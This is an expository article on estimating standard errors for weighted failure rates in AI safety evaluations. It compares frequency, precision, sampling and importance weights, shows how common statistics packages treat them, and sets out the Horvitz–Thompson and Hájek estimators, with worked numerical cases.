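# Variance estimation for weighted samples of AI evaluation prompts

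## Why evaluation prompts carry weights and what the error bar describes

A safety evaluation of a language model sends the model a set of prompts, grades each response as acceptable or as a failure, and reports the share of failures. The prompts usually stand in for something larger, such as a month of traffic on a chat service, and evaluators often let some of them count for more than others. Each prompt then carries a weight, and the evaluator reports a weighted failure rate: the sum of weight times outcome (1 for a failure, 0 otherwise), divided by the sum of the weights. With wᵢ for the weight of prompt i and yᵢ for its outcome,

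weighted failure rate = Σ wᵢyᵢ / Σ wᵢ

With equal weights this is the plain share of failures. Multiplying every weight by the same number leaves the rate as it was.

Any rate estimated from a sample of prompts is uncertain, and an error bar shows how uncertain. Variance estimation determines how wide the bar should be. Weights complicate this because two analysts can agree on every weight and outcome, and therefore on the rate, but still compute different error bars. They may interpret the weights differently, for example as counts of identical rows or as measures of each row's precision, or they may be generalising to different sets of prompts.

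### Where the weights come from

Serious failures are rare in ordinary traffic, so most prompts in a uniform sample come from conversations in which nothing goes wrong. An evaluator with access to logs can oversample risky conversations by dividing the log into strata, which are groups of prompts sampled separately, each at its own rate. One stratum might contain the conversations that a classifier flags as risky, and another all the rest. The risky stratum then makes up a far larger share of the test prompts than of traffic. A prompt's inclusion probability is the chance that this procedure selects it. Its sampling weight is one over that probability, which is the number of logged prompts it represents. If the evaluator picks 500 of 20,000 risky conversations at random, each has an inclusion probability of 1 in 40 and a weight of 40.

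Two invented cases show the arithmetic.

| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Logged conversations | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Risky conversations in the log | 20,000 (2%) | 100,000 (10%) |
| Prompts tested, risky / ordinary | 500 / 500 | 500 / 500 |
| Failures, risky / ordinary | 50 / 5 | 150 / 1 |
| Weight per prompt, risky / ordinary | 40 / 1,960 | 200 / 1,800 |
| Weighted failure rate | 1.18% | 3.18% |
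| Unweighted failure rate | 5.5% | 15.1% |

In Case 1, the 50 risky failures represent 50 × 40 = 2,000 failures in the log, and the 5 ordinary ones represent 5 × 1,960 = 9,800. The total is 11,800 in a million, or 1.18%. The unweighted 5.5% would be the service's failure rate only if half its traffic were in the risky stratum. The five ordinary failures supply 83% of the weighted total. One more ordinary failure would raise the rate by almost 0.2 percentage points, while one more risky failure would raise it by 0.004. In Case 2, the single ordinary failure supplies about 6% of the weighted total, and the risky stratum supplies the rest.

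*RealCompanion* (2026), a benchmark built on long real-world conversations, has a similar layout. One stratum samples the traffic proportionally but contains only 40 turns that require memory of earlier conversation, so a second stratum adds 364 turns chosen because they require it. The benchmark never pools the two to compute a rate, because a pooled figure "estimates neither the traffic nor the swept population". This is true of an unweighted pool, but weights can correct the pooled figure if the evaluator knows the inclusion probabilities and every part of the traffic had a nonzero probability.

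Software testers use the same method. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a replication study on language models for code, covers several schemes that pick test inputs at unequal rates and then correct for this to estimate the operational failure rate, which is the failure rate in actual use. One of the schemes corrects with the Hájek estimator, which is what survey statisticians call the weighted failure rate above when the weights are sampling weights.

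An evaluator without logs may start from a public prompt set and weight it to resemble deployment. A kind of prompt that is twice as common in deployment as in the public set gets a weight of 2, and one that is half as common gets 0.5. *Importance Sampling is All You Need* (2025) automates this for coding benchmarks. It trains one neural network to estimate how likely each prompt is under the source benchmark and another to do the same for the target, then compares the two estimates to get the weights. Weights only change how much each prompt in the set counts, so they cannot make up for a kind of query that the set lacks. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compared AdvBench and HarmBench, two public sets of harmful requests, with 9,089 real queries from the chat dataset LMSYS-Chat-1M. On a word-based measure of similarity, the benchmark prompts scored 0.18 against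 one another and 0.057 against the real queries, and a measure based on neural embeddings gave nearly the same gap. The paper adds that a set far from ordinary use could still be close to real attack traffic.

Weights can also come from duplicate prompts. If 300 users paste the same jailbreak text, an evaluator may keep one copy and give it a weight of 300.

An evaluator may give some items more weight because failures on them would do more harm or because they separate models better, regardless of how common those prompts are. *Revitalizing Saturated Benchmarks* (2025) weights items to spread out models that score almost alike. In one of its schemes, an item gets a weight of 2.0 if both the answer and the reasoning are wrong under any of the prompt types, 0.1 if both are right, and 1.0 otherwise. The resulting score may be useful for ranking models, but it is not the failure rate of any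 stream of prompts. The usual error-bar formulas require weights that were fixed beforehand, so they do not apply if the answers that set the weights also enter the score.

### Difficult prompts and ordinary traffic

In practice, weighted and unweighted rates can differ far more than in the two invented cases. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports results on production conversations chosen because earlier models handled them badly, and warns that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". The card also describes a pilot on representative traffic, where OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of the model's outputs would not violate its harassment policy, or about 47 violations per 100,000 outputs.

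*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI paper by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, compares how often GPT-5.4 produced disallowed content on difficult prompts and in production. It produced disallowed harassment on 21.0% of the difficult prompts and on 63.4 of every 100,000 production turns, a ratio of about 330. For sexual content, the figures were 6.7% and 110.2 per 100,000, a ratio of about 60. Harassment was therefore about three times as common as sexual content on the difficult prompts, but less common in production. For non-violent wrongdoing, the rate was 0.0% on the difficult prompts and 11.4 per 100,000 in production.

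Neither a single factor nor sampling weights can convert one column into the other. The difficult set consists of prompts that had already induced misbehaviour, so a prompt on which the earlier models behaved well had an inclusion probability of zero. Such a set can still show whether one model does better than another on hard cases. OpenAI uses it this way in its September 2026 safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, comparing that model with GPT-5.6 Sol on challenging requests from production.

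Williams and colleagues estimate rates from a uniform sample. They draw user turns at random from an older model's recent traffic, keep each conversation up to that turn, have the candidate model write the next response, and have an automated grader label it. Every eligible turn has the same inclusion probability, so all weights are equal and the unweighted rate is the right one. The ChatGPT samples exclude temporary chats, enterprise and API traffic, and conversations with file attachments, so the target population (the set or stream of prompts whose failure rate the evaluation is meant to estimate) is the traffic that remains.

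Uniform sampling requires a large sample to find rare failures. At the production rate for harassment, 1,000 uniformly drawn turns would contain 0.6 failures on average. The paper's more extreme example is a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, which a simulation of 1 million would probably miss (the chance of seeing it even once is roughly 10%). For such failures, the paper proposes that future versions of the method use stratified sampling to make misalignment more likely to turn up, then correct for the resulting bias. This proposal has the same structure as Cases 1 and 2, and anyone who adopts it will need a standard error for a weighted rate.

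### Standard errors and confidence intervals

If an evaluator repeated a study many times, each time with a fresh draw of prompts and fresh responses, the reported rate would vary slightly. The standard error is the standard deviation of those rates, which measures how far they typically fall from their average. Its square, the variance, is easier to calculate with because the variances of independent contributions add up. In practice, the evaluator has to estimate the standard error from a single run.

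For n independent prompts of equal weight and an observed failure share p, the estimated standard error is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this formula, along with a more general version for scores other than 0 and 1. Twelve failures among 1,000 prompts give a rate of 1.2% and a standard error of 0.34 percentage points. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the rate, from about 0.5% to 1.9% in this example.

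The 95% in a 95% confidence interval describes the procedure that produces the interval. If the standard error is right and there are enough failures, about 95 of every 100 studies will produce an interval that contains the true rate. The actual share of intervals that contain the true rate is called the coverage. When the standard error is underestimated, the intervals are too narrow and coverage falls below 95%.

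Case 1 also has 1,000 prompts and a rate close to 1.2%, but the formula for equal weights does not fit it. With equal weights, each failure raises the rate by 0.1 percentage points. In Case 1, an ordinary failure raises it by nearly twice that much, and a risky failure hardly raises it.

### What would change if the study were repeated

The definition of the standard error does not specify what "repeating the study" involves. There are three common answers, and each corresponds to a different target.

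The narrowest target is the fixed prompt set. A repetition uses the same 1,000 prompts with the same weights, and the only thing that varies is the model's output, since language models usually choose their words partly at random. Let pᵢ be the probability that the model fails on prompt i, and let the evaluator collect K independent responses to each prompt. The average outcome on prompt i then has variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/K. It enters the weighted rate multiplied by its normalised weight wᵢ/W, where W is the sum of all the weights, and multiplying a quantity by a constant multiplies its variance by the square of that constant. Adding up over independent prompts gives

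variance = Σ (wᵢ/W)² × pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/K

Case 1 has only one response per prompt (K = 1), so its numbers do not determine this sum. They would fit a model that always fails on 55 of the prompts and never on the others. Every pᵢ would then be 0 or 1, the variance would be zero, and a rerun would reproduce 1.18% exactly. They would also fit a model with a 10% chance of failure on every risky prompt and a 1% chance on every ordinary one, and the standard error would then be 0.44 percentage points. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about coding benchmarks, where an interval for the fixed set requires at least two runs per problem. With K runs and an observed failure share p̂ᵢ on prompt i, K/(K − 1) × p̂ᵢ(1 − p̂ᵢ) estimates pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) without bias.

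A wider target is the finite log from which the prompts came. The million conversations stay fixed, but each repetition draws a new sample of 500 from each stratum. One sample might include five ordinary conversations on which the model fails, and the next might include two or nine. Differences between prompts now contribute to the variance along with the randomness of the responses. The evaluator set the selection probabilities, so estimating the variance from selection requires no assumptions about how users behave. This part of the variance would be zero if the evaluator tested the whole log.

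The widest target is the population of possible prompts, of which the log is itself only a sample. Other users, or the same users on another day, would have written other things. Miller takes this view and treats the questions of an evaluation as random draws from an unseen, infinite super-population. For n equally weighted questions the variance of the average score is then

variance = (variance of xᵢ between questions + average response variance) / n

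where xᵢ is the model's expected score on question i. Repeated responses shrink only the second term. In Miller's example the expected scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two terms are 1/12 and 1/6, and unlimited resampling removes at most two thirds of the variance.

When the sample is a small part of the log, the standard error is almost the same whether the target is the log or the wider population. In Case 1 the evaluator tests 2.5% of the risky stratum and 0.05% of the ordinary one, so that choice makes almost no difference. The choice between the fixed set and either of the larger targets matters much more. Zhou and colleagues ran 16 models five times each on 99 programming problems and examined the effect of treating each model's 495 runs as one simple sample. For the median model, the resulting interval was about half as wide as it should be for new problems and about twice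 as wide as it should be for the original 99. On average, a model got the same result on all five runs for 80% of the problems, so most of the spread was between problems, and rerunning the same problems would not change that spread.

Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, builds confidence intervals for a fixed set of problems and gives the limiting case, in which a model always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Every rerun scores 50%, so the fixed-set variance is zero. An analyst who treats 1,000 such problems as a sample from a population must still report a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, because another sample would contain a different mix of problems the model can and can't solve.

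Miller and Ye estimate different things, so they do not contradict each other. Ye recommends the fixed set for reporting a score on a published benchmark, comparing two models on the same problems and auditing a closed collection of items, and accepts the super-population where the problems stand in for a larger class of tasks. *New Report*, a summary by the US standards institute NIST of its February 2026 publication AI 800-3, makes the same distinction between "benchmark accuracy" and "generalized accuracy", and notes that two models may differ significantly on the first and not on the second. The super-population view assumes that the problems can be treated as a random sample from a larger population, which the evaluator often cannot check. Zhou and colleagues used the most recent problems on a website instead of drawing at random from a defined population, and they call the super-population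 reading of their data an idealisation.

The weights in a weighted failure rate usually determine what the error bar should describe. Weights of 40 and 1,960 make sense only if the prompts represent the log or the traffic behind it, so an evaluator who reports 1.18% as the failure rate of that traffic has to account for the random selection of prompts in the error bar. The fixed-set formula omits this source of error. That formula is still right for a narrower question, such as whether a new model version fails less often on these same 1,000 prompts with these same weights.

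None of these standard errors accounts for changes in the traffic. Williams and colleagues describe their forecasts as conditional on the sampled traffic, since new applications, world events and the time of year alter what people ask. A standard error computed from a January log applies to January's traffic, and using it for June requires a separate argument that traffic in the two months is similar.

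## Frequency weights and precision weights

In Case 1, the weights of 40 and 1,960 are the numbers of logged conversations that each tested prompt represents. A statistics program receives only the numbers and may be built to treat them as another kind of weight. Lumley (2020), who writes the survey package for R, distinguishes three common meanings in the blog post *Weights in statistics*. A frequency weight is the number of identical observations that one row of data represents. A precision weight is proportional to one over the variance of an observation, so a row with a weight of 10 has a tenth of the variance of a row with a weight of 1. Lumley calls weights like those in Cases 1 and 2 sampling weights.

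Frequency, precision and sampling weights all give the same weighted mean. With frequency weights, the analyst copies each row as often as its weight indicates and takes the ordinary average. With precision weights, the weighted mean is the best way to combine measurements of the same quantity that differ in accuracy. With sampling weights, Σ wᵢyᵢ estimates the number of failures in the target population, Σ wᵢ estimates the size of that population, and the rate is their ratio. If a program treats the weights as the wrong type, only the standard error is affected, so checking the rate cannot reveal the mistake.

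### The frequency-weight calculation

To treat the weights of Case 1 as frequencies, copy each risky row 40 times and each ordinary row 1,960 times. The expanded table has N = Σ wᵢ = 1,000,000 rows, and 11,800 of them are failures. With p for the weighted failure rate, the ordinary variance of the outcomes in this table is

outcome variance = Σ wᵢ(yᵢ − p)² / (N − 1)

For outcomes of 0 and 1 this is almost exactly p(1 − p), or 0.0117 in Case 1. It describes how much a single row varies. The average of N independent rows has a variance N times smaller, so the variance of the rate is

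frequency-weight variance = Σ wᵢ(yᵢ − p)² / (N(N − 1))

The standard error for Case 1 is the square root of 0.0117/1,000,000, which is 0.000108, or 0.011 percentage points. The same steps give 0.018 percentage points for Case 2.

Lumley's printed formula for frequency weights gives the outcome variance but omits the final division by N. Used as printed, it would give Case 1 a standard error of 10.8 percentage points on a rate of 1.18%. The omission is evidently a slip, because Lumley goes on to explain that multiplying every weight by the same number changes the frequency-weight variance. That is true of the full formula, but in the printed one the multiplier nearly cancels.

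A standard error of 0.011 points puts the 95% interval for Case 1 at 1.16% to 1.20%. This cannot be right for the failure rate of the traffic, because one more ordinary failure would move the rate by 18 standard errors. Intervals this narrow would have 95% coverage only if nearly every repetition of the study found the same number of ordinary failures.

### Dependence on the scale of the weights

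If the service had logged N = 100 million conversations in the same proportions, every weight in Case 1 would be 100 times as large, at 4,000 and 196,000. The rate would still be 1.18%, but the frequency-weight standard error would fall tenfold, to 0.0011 points. In general, multiplying the weights by c divides this standard error by the square root of c. An evaluator who passes sampling weights to a frequency-weight formula therefore gets a standard error that shrinks as the log grows, even with the same 1,000 graded responses.

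Precision weights do not have this problem. The formula starts from the assumption that observation i has variance σ²/wᵢ, where σ² is unknown but the same for every row. The precision of the mean (one over its variance) is the sum of the separate precisions, Σ wᵢ/σ². The analyst estimates σ² by Σ wᵢ(yᵢ − p)²/(n − 1), where n is the number of actual rows, and obtains

precision-weight variance = Σ wᵢ(yᵢ − p)² / (W(n − 1))

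with W again the sum of the weights. Multiplying all the weights by 100 multiplies both the numerator and W by 100, so the result stays the same. For outcomes of 0 and 1 the formula reduces to p(1 − p)/(n − 1), which gives standard errors of 0.34 points for Case 1 and 0.56 for Case 2.

A common fix for the frequency-weight problem is to rescale the weights so that they sum to the number of rows. The weights become 0.04 and 1.96 in Case 1, and 0.2 and 1.8 in Case 2. N then equals n, so the frequency formula also reduces to p(1 − p)/(n − 1). Stata rescales precision weights in this way and then uses them as frequencies, as Seibold (2025) explains in *Weighting in Econometric Analysis*.

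| Standard error, in percentage points | Case 1 (rate 1.18%) | Case 2 (rate 3.18%) |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency formula, raw weights | 0.011 | 0.018 |
| Frequency formula, raw weights × 100 | 0.0011 | 0.0018 |
| Frequency formula, weights rescaled to sum to 1,000 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| Precision formula, any scale | 0.34 | 0.56 |

### What the rescaled weights measure

The figures of 0.34 and 0.56 are easier to accept by mistake than 0.011 because they look reasonable. The weights affect only p in the formula p(1 − p)/(n − 1), so its square root is the standard error for a different study, in which the evaluator drew 1,000 prompts at random from the whole log and found the same failure rate.

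In Case 1, a simple random sample would contain about 980 ordinary prompts. The study tested only 500, and ordinary failures supply 83% of the weighted total. The evaluator therefore has less information about ordinary prompts, the stratum that contributes most to the total, than a simple random sample would provide, so 0.34 is too small. In Case 2, a simple random sample would contain about 100 risky prompts. The study tested 500, and risky failures supply 94% of the total, so 0.56 is too large. Finding the right values requires a calculation from the sampling design, using squared weights.

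The assumption behind precision weights leads to the same conclusion. An ordinary prompt in Case 1 has 49 times the weight of a risky one, so the formula treats the outcome on a risky prompt as having 49 times the variance. The observed failure shares of 10% and 1% give outcome variances of 0.09 and 0.0099, a ratio of 9. Ordinary outcomes are therefore noisier than the weights imply, and since they have most of the weight, the standard error is too small. In Case 2 the weights imply a ratio of 9, but the observed ratio is about 105 (0.21 against 0.002), so the heavily weighted outcomes are much less noisy than the weights imply.

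Lucas (2018), in *Frequencies, Unequal Variance Weights, and Sampling Weights*, compared procedures in the statistics package SAS and found that rescaled weights can make standard errors too small or too large. He drew samples from a population of one million and fitted logistic regressions, which model the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. One sample took 500 cases from each of four groups of very different sizes. In that sample, rescaled weights gave a standard error of 0.274 for the intercept, compared with 0.308 from the survey procedure, which uses the sampling design. For one group's coefficient, the standard error was 0.475 with rescaled weights and 0.355 with the survey procedure.

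Another of Lucas's samples took 1,000 cases with the outcome of interest and 1,000 without it, although only 5% of the population had it. Rescaled weights gave standard errors about twice as large as the design-based ones. An evaluator cannot sample by outcome, because nobody knows which prompts will cause failures until the model has answered. But sampling with a classifier that flags risky prompts well comes close, as in Case 2, where 150 of the 151 failures were in the risky stratum. Lucas recommends the survey procedures for standard errors and tests, and rescaling for automated selection of predictive models, which those procedures do not offer.

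### When a row stands for several results

Frequency weights are correct for a compressed table. If 1,000 equally weighted prompts produce 12 failures, an analyst can store the results in two rows, one for failures with a weight of 12 and one for acceptable responses with a weight of 988. The frequency formula gives a standard error of 0.34 percentage points, the same as the full table of 1,000 rows. *Weighted Generalized Linear Models*, in the documentation for the Python library statsmodels, combines 6,366 survey records into 476 distinct rows with counts. A regression on the short table reproduces the estimates and standard errors from the long one.

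This works because each unit of weight represents one observed result and the analysis treats the results as independent. A weight for how common a prompt is in traffic does not meet the first condition. If 300 users paste the same jailbreak text and the evaluator runs it once, there is one result. If the evaluator runs it 300 times and grades every response, there are 300 results, and the table needs two rows, perhaps one for 12 failures and one for 288 acceptable responses. Frequency weights then give the right standard error for the model's failure probability on that text, but repeated responses to one prompt carry no information about other prompts.

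Suppose that one prompt occurred 1,960 times in the log and that the model has a 10% chance of failing on it each time. If the model answered all 1,960 occurrences independently, the number of failures would average 196, with a standard deviation of 13. An evaluator who runs the prompt once and multiplies by 1,960 will report either 0 or 1,960 failures. The average over many repetitions is still 196, but the standard deviation is 588, which is larger by a factor of roughly 44, the square root of 1,960. The frequency formula uses the smaller standard deviation because it treats the copies as separate responses. In Case 1 the evaluator has even less information, because the 1,960 conversations behind each ordinary prompt are all different and the model has answered only one of them.

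Precision weights are appropriate when each row is an average. For example, an analyst might have only the failure rates of several batches of prompts, drawn from the same stream but different in size. If the prompts are independent, the failure rate of a batch of 400 has a quarter of the variance of the rate of a batch of 100, so the batch sizes can be used as precision weights.

*Analytic weights*, a post on Stata's blog, tests this use with simulated school districts that report averages over 1 to 50 students ("analytic weights" is Stata's name for precision weights). The weighted regression's intervals had 95.1% coverage and an average width of 1.86. Without weights, the intervals were 3.24 wide and had 93.4% coverage, which fell to 73.7% with the usual formula for equal variances. In another simulation, where errors were shared within clusters, weighting raised the typical error from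 3.45 to 5.12. A shared error does not average out as a group grows, so weighting by group size overstates the precision of large groups. The post also warns that researchers misuse these weights in place of sampling weights.

### Importance weights

Some weights have none of these three meanings. Lumley puts them in another category, importance weights, a name taken from Stata. They enter the weighted mean in the usual way but do not imply any particular variance formula. The name is unfortunate because importance sampling, which one of the coding-benchmark papers uses to match a target distribution, produces weights that act much more like sampling weights.

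Emphasis weights that an evaluator chooses are importance weights. Tripling the weight of prompts about weapons, for example, does not add graded responses or logged conversations, or make the outcomes on those prompts less variable. The standard error must be based on how the evaluator chose the prompts and what would change if the evaluation were repeated. If the prompt set is fixed and the weights were set in advance, the fixed-set formula for response randomness applies, with the weights treated as constants.

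When the prompts are a sample from a log, the evaluator needs to keep the sampling weight and the emphasis in separate columns. A weapons prompt with a sampling weight of 40 and an emphasis of 3 has a weight of 120 in the rate. If the evaluator declares 120 as the sampling weight, the program will use an inclusion probability of 1 in 120 instead of the correct 1 in 40.

*Importance weights* (Lumley, 2024) describes a related problem in telephone surveys that draw one sample from mobile numbers and another from landlines. People with both kinds of phone are on both lists, so adding the two samples would count them twice. A simple correction is to halve their weights. This gives the right estimate, but a program that treats the halved weights as sampling weights computes the wrong variance, because half a sampling weight is no longer the reciprocal of a selection probability. An evaluator would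 have the same problem after drawing one sample from the whole log and another from the conversations that a classifier flagged, since a flagged conversation can be drawn in either sample.

### What statistical software assumes

Stata is the most explicit of the common packages about the type of weight. Its manual chapter *Language syntax* lists fweight for frequencies (integers only), aweight for precision weights, pweight for sampling weights and iweight for importance weights. Importance weights have no formal statistical definition in the manual, and their treatment depends on the command. If a user types only "weight", the command uses the kind it treats as natural and displays a message naming it. In the manual's example, the command for summary statistics assumes aweight. With pweight, as Seibold notes, Stata automatically switches to robust variance estimation, but the user still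 has to declare any strata or clusters through the survey commands.

In SAS, a FREQ statement declares frequencies and a WEIGHT statement declares other weights, but the effect of WEIGHT depends on the procedure. Lucas took a simple random sample of 200 from a population of one million, so every case had a sampling weight of 5,000. In a linear regression, the intercept's standard error was 0.742 both without weights and with a WEIGHT statement, but 0.010 with the same weights in a FREQ statement. In logistic regressions on a sample of 2,000, WEIGHT and FREQ both reduced the intercept's standard error from 0.289 to 0.013.

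The difference comes from σ². A linear regression estimates σ² from the data, so the scale of the weights cancels. In a logistic regression, the variance of an outcome follows from its probability, so there is no separate σ² to offset the scale, and a weight of 500 acts like 500 observations. The same thing happened when statsmodels refitted its compressed survey data with precision weights instead of frequency weights. The model assumed counts whose variance equals their mean, so the standard errors did not change. However, the program's separate estimate of excess variation was 68.5 instead of the correct 5.1, because it counted the 476 compressed rows rather than the 6,366 original records.

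R has the same division. Its linear regression function, lm, treats weights as inversely proportional to variances. In an exchange on an R mailing list, *Discrepant lm() and survreg() standard errors with weighted fits*, Therneau (2014) fitted a line to six points and got a standard error of 0.904 for the intercept. Entering every point twice reduced it to 0.572, while giving every point a weight of 2 left it at 0.904. (Therneau describes the reduction as a factor of the square root of 2, but with so few points the change in degrees of freedom makes it 1.58.) R's survival regression function, survreg, by default treats a weight of 2 as two copies. Asked which behaviour was right, Therneau answered "Neither or both", since the programmer of each routine chooses one.

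ten Cate (2017), in *Discourage the weights= option of lm with summarized data*, asked R's developers to advise against using lm's weights for compressed tables, because the standard errors come out too large. The current help page, the R Project's *Fitting Linear Models*, still mentions that use, but it cautions that the degrees of freedom may be wrong for replication weights and that standard errors need care. For yes-or-no outcomes, many analysts would use R's glm function with a binomial model, and there, according to the R Project's *glm*, the weights give the number of trials. An analyst who passes the raw weights of Case 1 to lm and then to glm will get the same rate from both, with standard errors that differ by a factor of about 32.

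SPSS treats weights as frequencies everywhere except in its Complex Samples module, according to UCLA's guide *Types of weights*. IBM's support note *Inconsistency in the output when using weighting procedure* directs users with sampling weights to that module. The note also explains how to rescale weights to an average of 1, but only for users who want means and proportions without standard errors.

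Rescaling can even distort the rate in SPSS. According to IBM's *Weight cases*, most procedures round fractional weights to the nearest integer, and SPSS excludes cases with a weight of zero. In Case 1, the rescaled weights of 0.04 and 1.96 would round to 0 and 2, so every risky prompt would drop out and the reported rate would be 1.0% instead of 1.18%. In Case 2, the weights of 0.2 and 1.8 would also round to 0 and 2, and the rate would fall from 3.18% to 0.2%.

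The statsmodels class DescrStatsW computes weighted means in Python. Its documentation describes the weights as case weights, and the class sets the number of observations equal to their sum. It accepts fractional weights without rounding them, so it returns 0.011 for the raw weights of Case 1 and 0.34 for the rescaled ones.

The table below applies each documented rule to the raw weights of the two cases, in a model with no predictors. It shows logistic results in percentage points, converted from log-odds.

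| Program and option | Treatment of the weights | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stata, fweight | frequency | 0.011 | 0.018 |
| Stata, aweight | precision | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| Stata, pweight | sampling | robust formula | robust formula |
| SAS, FREQ | frequency | 0.011 | 0.018 |
| SAS, WEIGHT, linear regression | precision | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| SAS, WEIGHT, logistic regression | acts as frequency | 0.011 | 0.018 |
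| SPSS, Weight Cases | frequency | 0.011 | 0.018 |
| R, lm | precision | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| R, glm, binomial | number of trials | 0.011 | 0.018 |
| statsmodels, DescrStatsW | frequency | 0.011 | 0.018 |

UCLA suggests experimenting when the documentation for a SAS procedure is unclear. One test that works in any package is to multiply all the weights by 100 and rerun the analysis. If the standard error falls tenfold, the program is treating the weights as counts. If it stays the same, the program may be using either a precision formula or one meant for sampling weights. The data of Case 1 can distinguish the two, because a precision formula will return 0.34.

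## Design-based variance from known sampling probabilities

The frequency and precision formulas need only a column of weights and a column of outcomes. A design-based variance also needs the rule the evaluator used to select the prompts, because it measures how much the rate would change if the same rule picked a different sample. It treats each outcome as a fixed number, as if the model had already answered all million conversations and the evaluator could read only 1,000 of the answers.

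### The Horvitz–Thompson estimator

Survey texts call πᵢ, the probability that prompt i enters the sample, the first-order inclusion probability, and πᵢⱼ, the probability that prompts i and j both enter, the joint inclusion probability. In Case 1, πᵢ is 0.025 for a risky conversation. For two risky conversations, πᵢⱼ is (500/20,000) × (499/19,999). This is slightly less than 0.025² because a conversation that enters the sample takes up one of the 500 places. A risky and an ordinary conversation come from separate draws, so their joint probability is the product of their first-order probabilities.

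The Horvitz–Thompson estimator divides each sampled outcome by its inclusion probability, adds up the results and divides by the known size N of the log:

Horvitz–Thompson rate = (1/N) Σ yᵢ/πᵢ

Prompt i contributes yᵢ/πᵢ to the sum with probability πᵢ and 0 otherwise, so it contributes yᵢ on average. The estimator is therefore unbiased, meaning that its average over all possible samples equals the failure rate of the log.

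Its variance follows from the same reasoning. Whether prompt i enters the sample is a variable that takes the values 0 and 1, with variance πᵢ(1 − πᵢ). For two prompts, the covariance is πᵢⱼ − πᵢπⱼ. Adding over all pairs in the log, and writing πᵢᵢ for πᵢ, gives

variance = (1/N²) Σᵢ Σⱼ (πᵢⱼ − πᵢπⱼ) × (yᵢ/πᵢ) × (yⱼ/πⱼ)

To estimate this from a sample, the evaluator sums over only the sampled pairs and divides each term by πᵢⱼ. The estimate is unbiased if every unit and every pair of units has a nonzero chance of selection (Dagdoug and Haziza, 2026, *Machine learning methods for finite population parameter estimation in survey sampling*). Systematic sampling violates the condition on pairs. An evaluator who takes every 2,000th conversation from a random starting point can never draw two neighbouring conversations together, even though each conversation has the same known chance of selection.

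The double sum simplifies under Poisson sampling, where each prompt is selected independently of the others. Then πᵢⱼ = πᵢπⱼ for different prompts, so their terms are zero and the variance estimate is (1/N²) Σ (1 − πᵢ)yᵢ²/πᵢ² over the sample.

### Dividing by the estimated size of the log

The weighted failure rate divides by Σ wᵢ instead of N. With wᵢ = 1/πᵢ, that sum is a Horvitz–Thompson estimate of the number of prompts in the log, and the ratio is the Hájek estimator. In Cases 1 and 2, dividing by N would give the same result, because the evaluator fixed the number of prompts per stratum and the weights therefore sum to 1,000,000 in every possible sample. Lee (2026), in *Logistic Regression Equivalent Weights for Survey Inference*, notes that the Hájek and Horvitz–Thompson estimators coincide whenever the weights sum to the population size.

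The Horvitz–Thompson and Hájek estimators can give different estimates when the sample size is random. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026), a study of automated redaction for race-blind criminal charging, used human reviewers to check a language model's assessments of 4,879 documents. The plan was to review 80 of the 2,081 short documents and 20 of the 2,798 long ones, but independent draws within each group produced 78 short documents and 25 long ones. The sampling weights are about 26 for short documents and 140 for long ones, so they sum to about 5,530 over the sample, 13% more than the actual number of documents. If every document had contained a name, the Horvitz–Thompson estimate of the share with names would have been 113%, while the Hájek estimate would have been 100%.

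This correction introduces a small bias, since the average of a ratio generally differs from the ratio of the averages. *Optimally Leveraging Density and Locality to Support LIMIT Queries* (2016), on approximate answers to database queries, explains that the bias stays small because the numerator and denominator are each unbiased and the bias of their ratio falls as the sample grows.

*Functional central limit theorems for single-stage samplings designs* (2015) reports the size of the bias in a simulation estimating a poverty rate of about 34%. In one design, half of the population had four times the inclusion probability of the other half, and the draws were independent. With samples of about 50 from a population of 10,000, the Hájek estimate averaged 2.95% below the true value and the Horvitz–Thompson estimate 2.06% below. (A poverty rate depends on an estimated median, so even the Horvitz–Thompson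 estimate has some bias here.) With samples of about 500, these figures fell to 0.20% and 0.05%. Coverage of the 95% intervals was close to nominal, at 93.6% for Hájek and 94.3% for Horvitz–Thompson with the small samples, and 94.8% and 94.5% with the large ones.

The Hájek estimator usually varies less than the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. Khan and Ugander (2021), in *Adaptive normalization for IPW estimation*, illustrate this with ten units that all have an outcome of 1. Nine have an inclusion probability of 0.5, and the tenth has a probability of 1 in 100,000. If the sample contains four of the nine, the Horvitz–Thompson estimate of the mean is 0.8. If it also contains the tenth, the estimate jumps to about 10,000. The Hájek estimate is 1 in both samples, because the tenth unit's large weight enters both the numerator and the denominator. *Spillover Effects in Experimental Data* (2020)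 reports a simulation in which the Hájek estimator had a smaller standard deviation and a smaller overall error, with little added bias.

The Hájek estimator usually has lower variance than the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, but oversampling risky prompts can produce an exception. Khan and Ugander's large-sample variance formulas differ in only one term, which uses the squared outcomes for Horvitz–Thompson and the squared distances of the outcomes from their mean for Hájek. Hájek's advantage shrinks, or even reverses, when units with high outcomes also have high inclusion probabilities, which is what an evaluator hopes to achieve with a risk classifier. If the evaluator had selected the prompts of Case 2 by independent draws at the same rates and found the same results, the standard error would be 0.30 percentage points for Horvitz–Thompson and 0.32 for Hájek. In Case 1 it would be 0.44 for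 both.

The comparison changes if the evaluator reports the share of acceptable responses, which is 98.82% in Case 1. With independent draws, the Horvitz–Thompson estimate of this share would have a standard error of 4.4 points, ten times that of the failure rate estimate from the same data. Almost every outcome is now 1, so random variation in the number of prompts directly affects the estimate. *Causal inference in network experiments* (2023) lists nearly constant outcomes among the conditions that favour the Hájek estimator. The Hájek estimator has a standard error of 0.44 points for either share, and its estimates of the two shares always sum to 100%.

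### Linearisation

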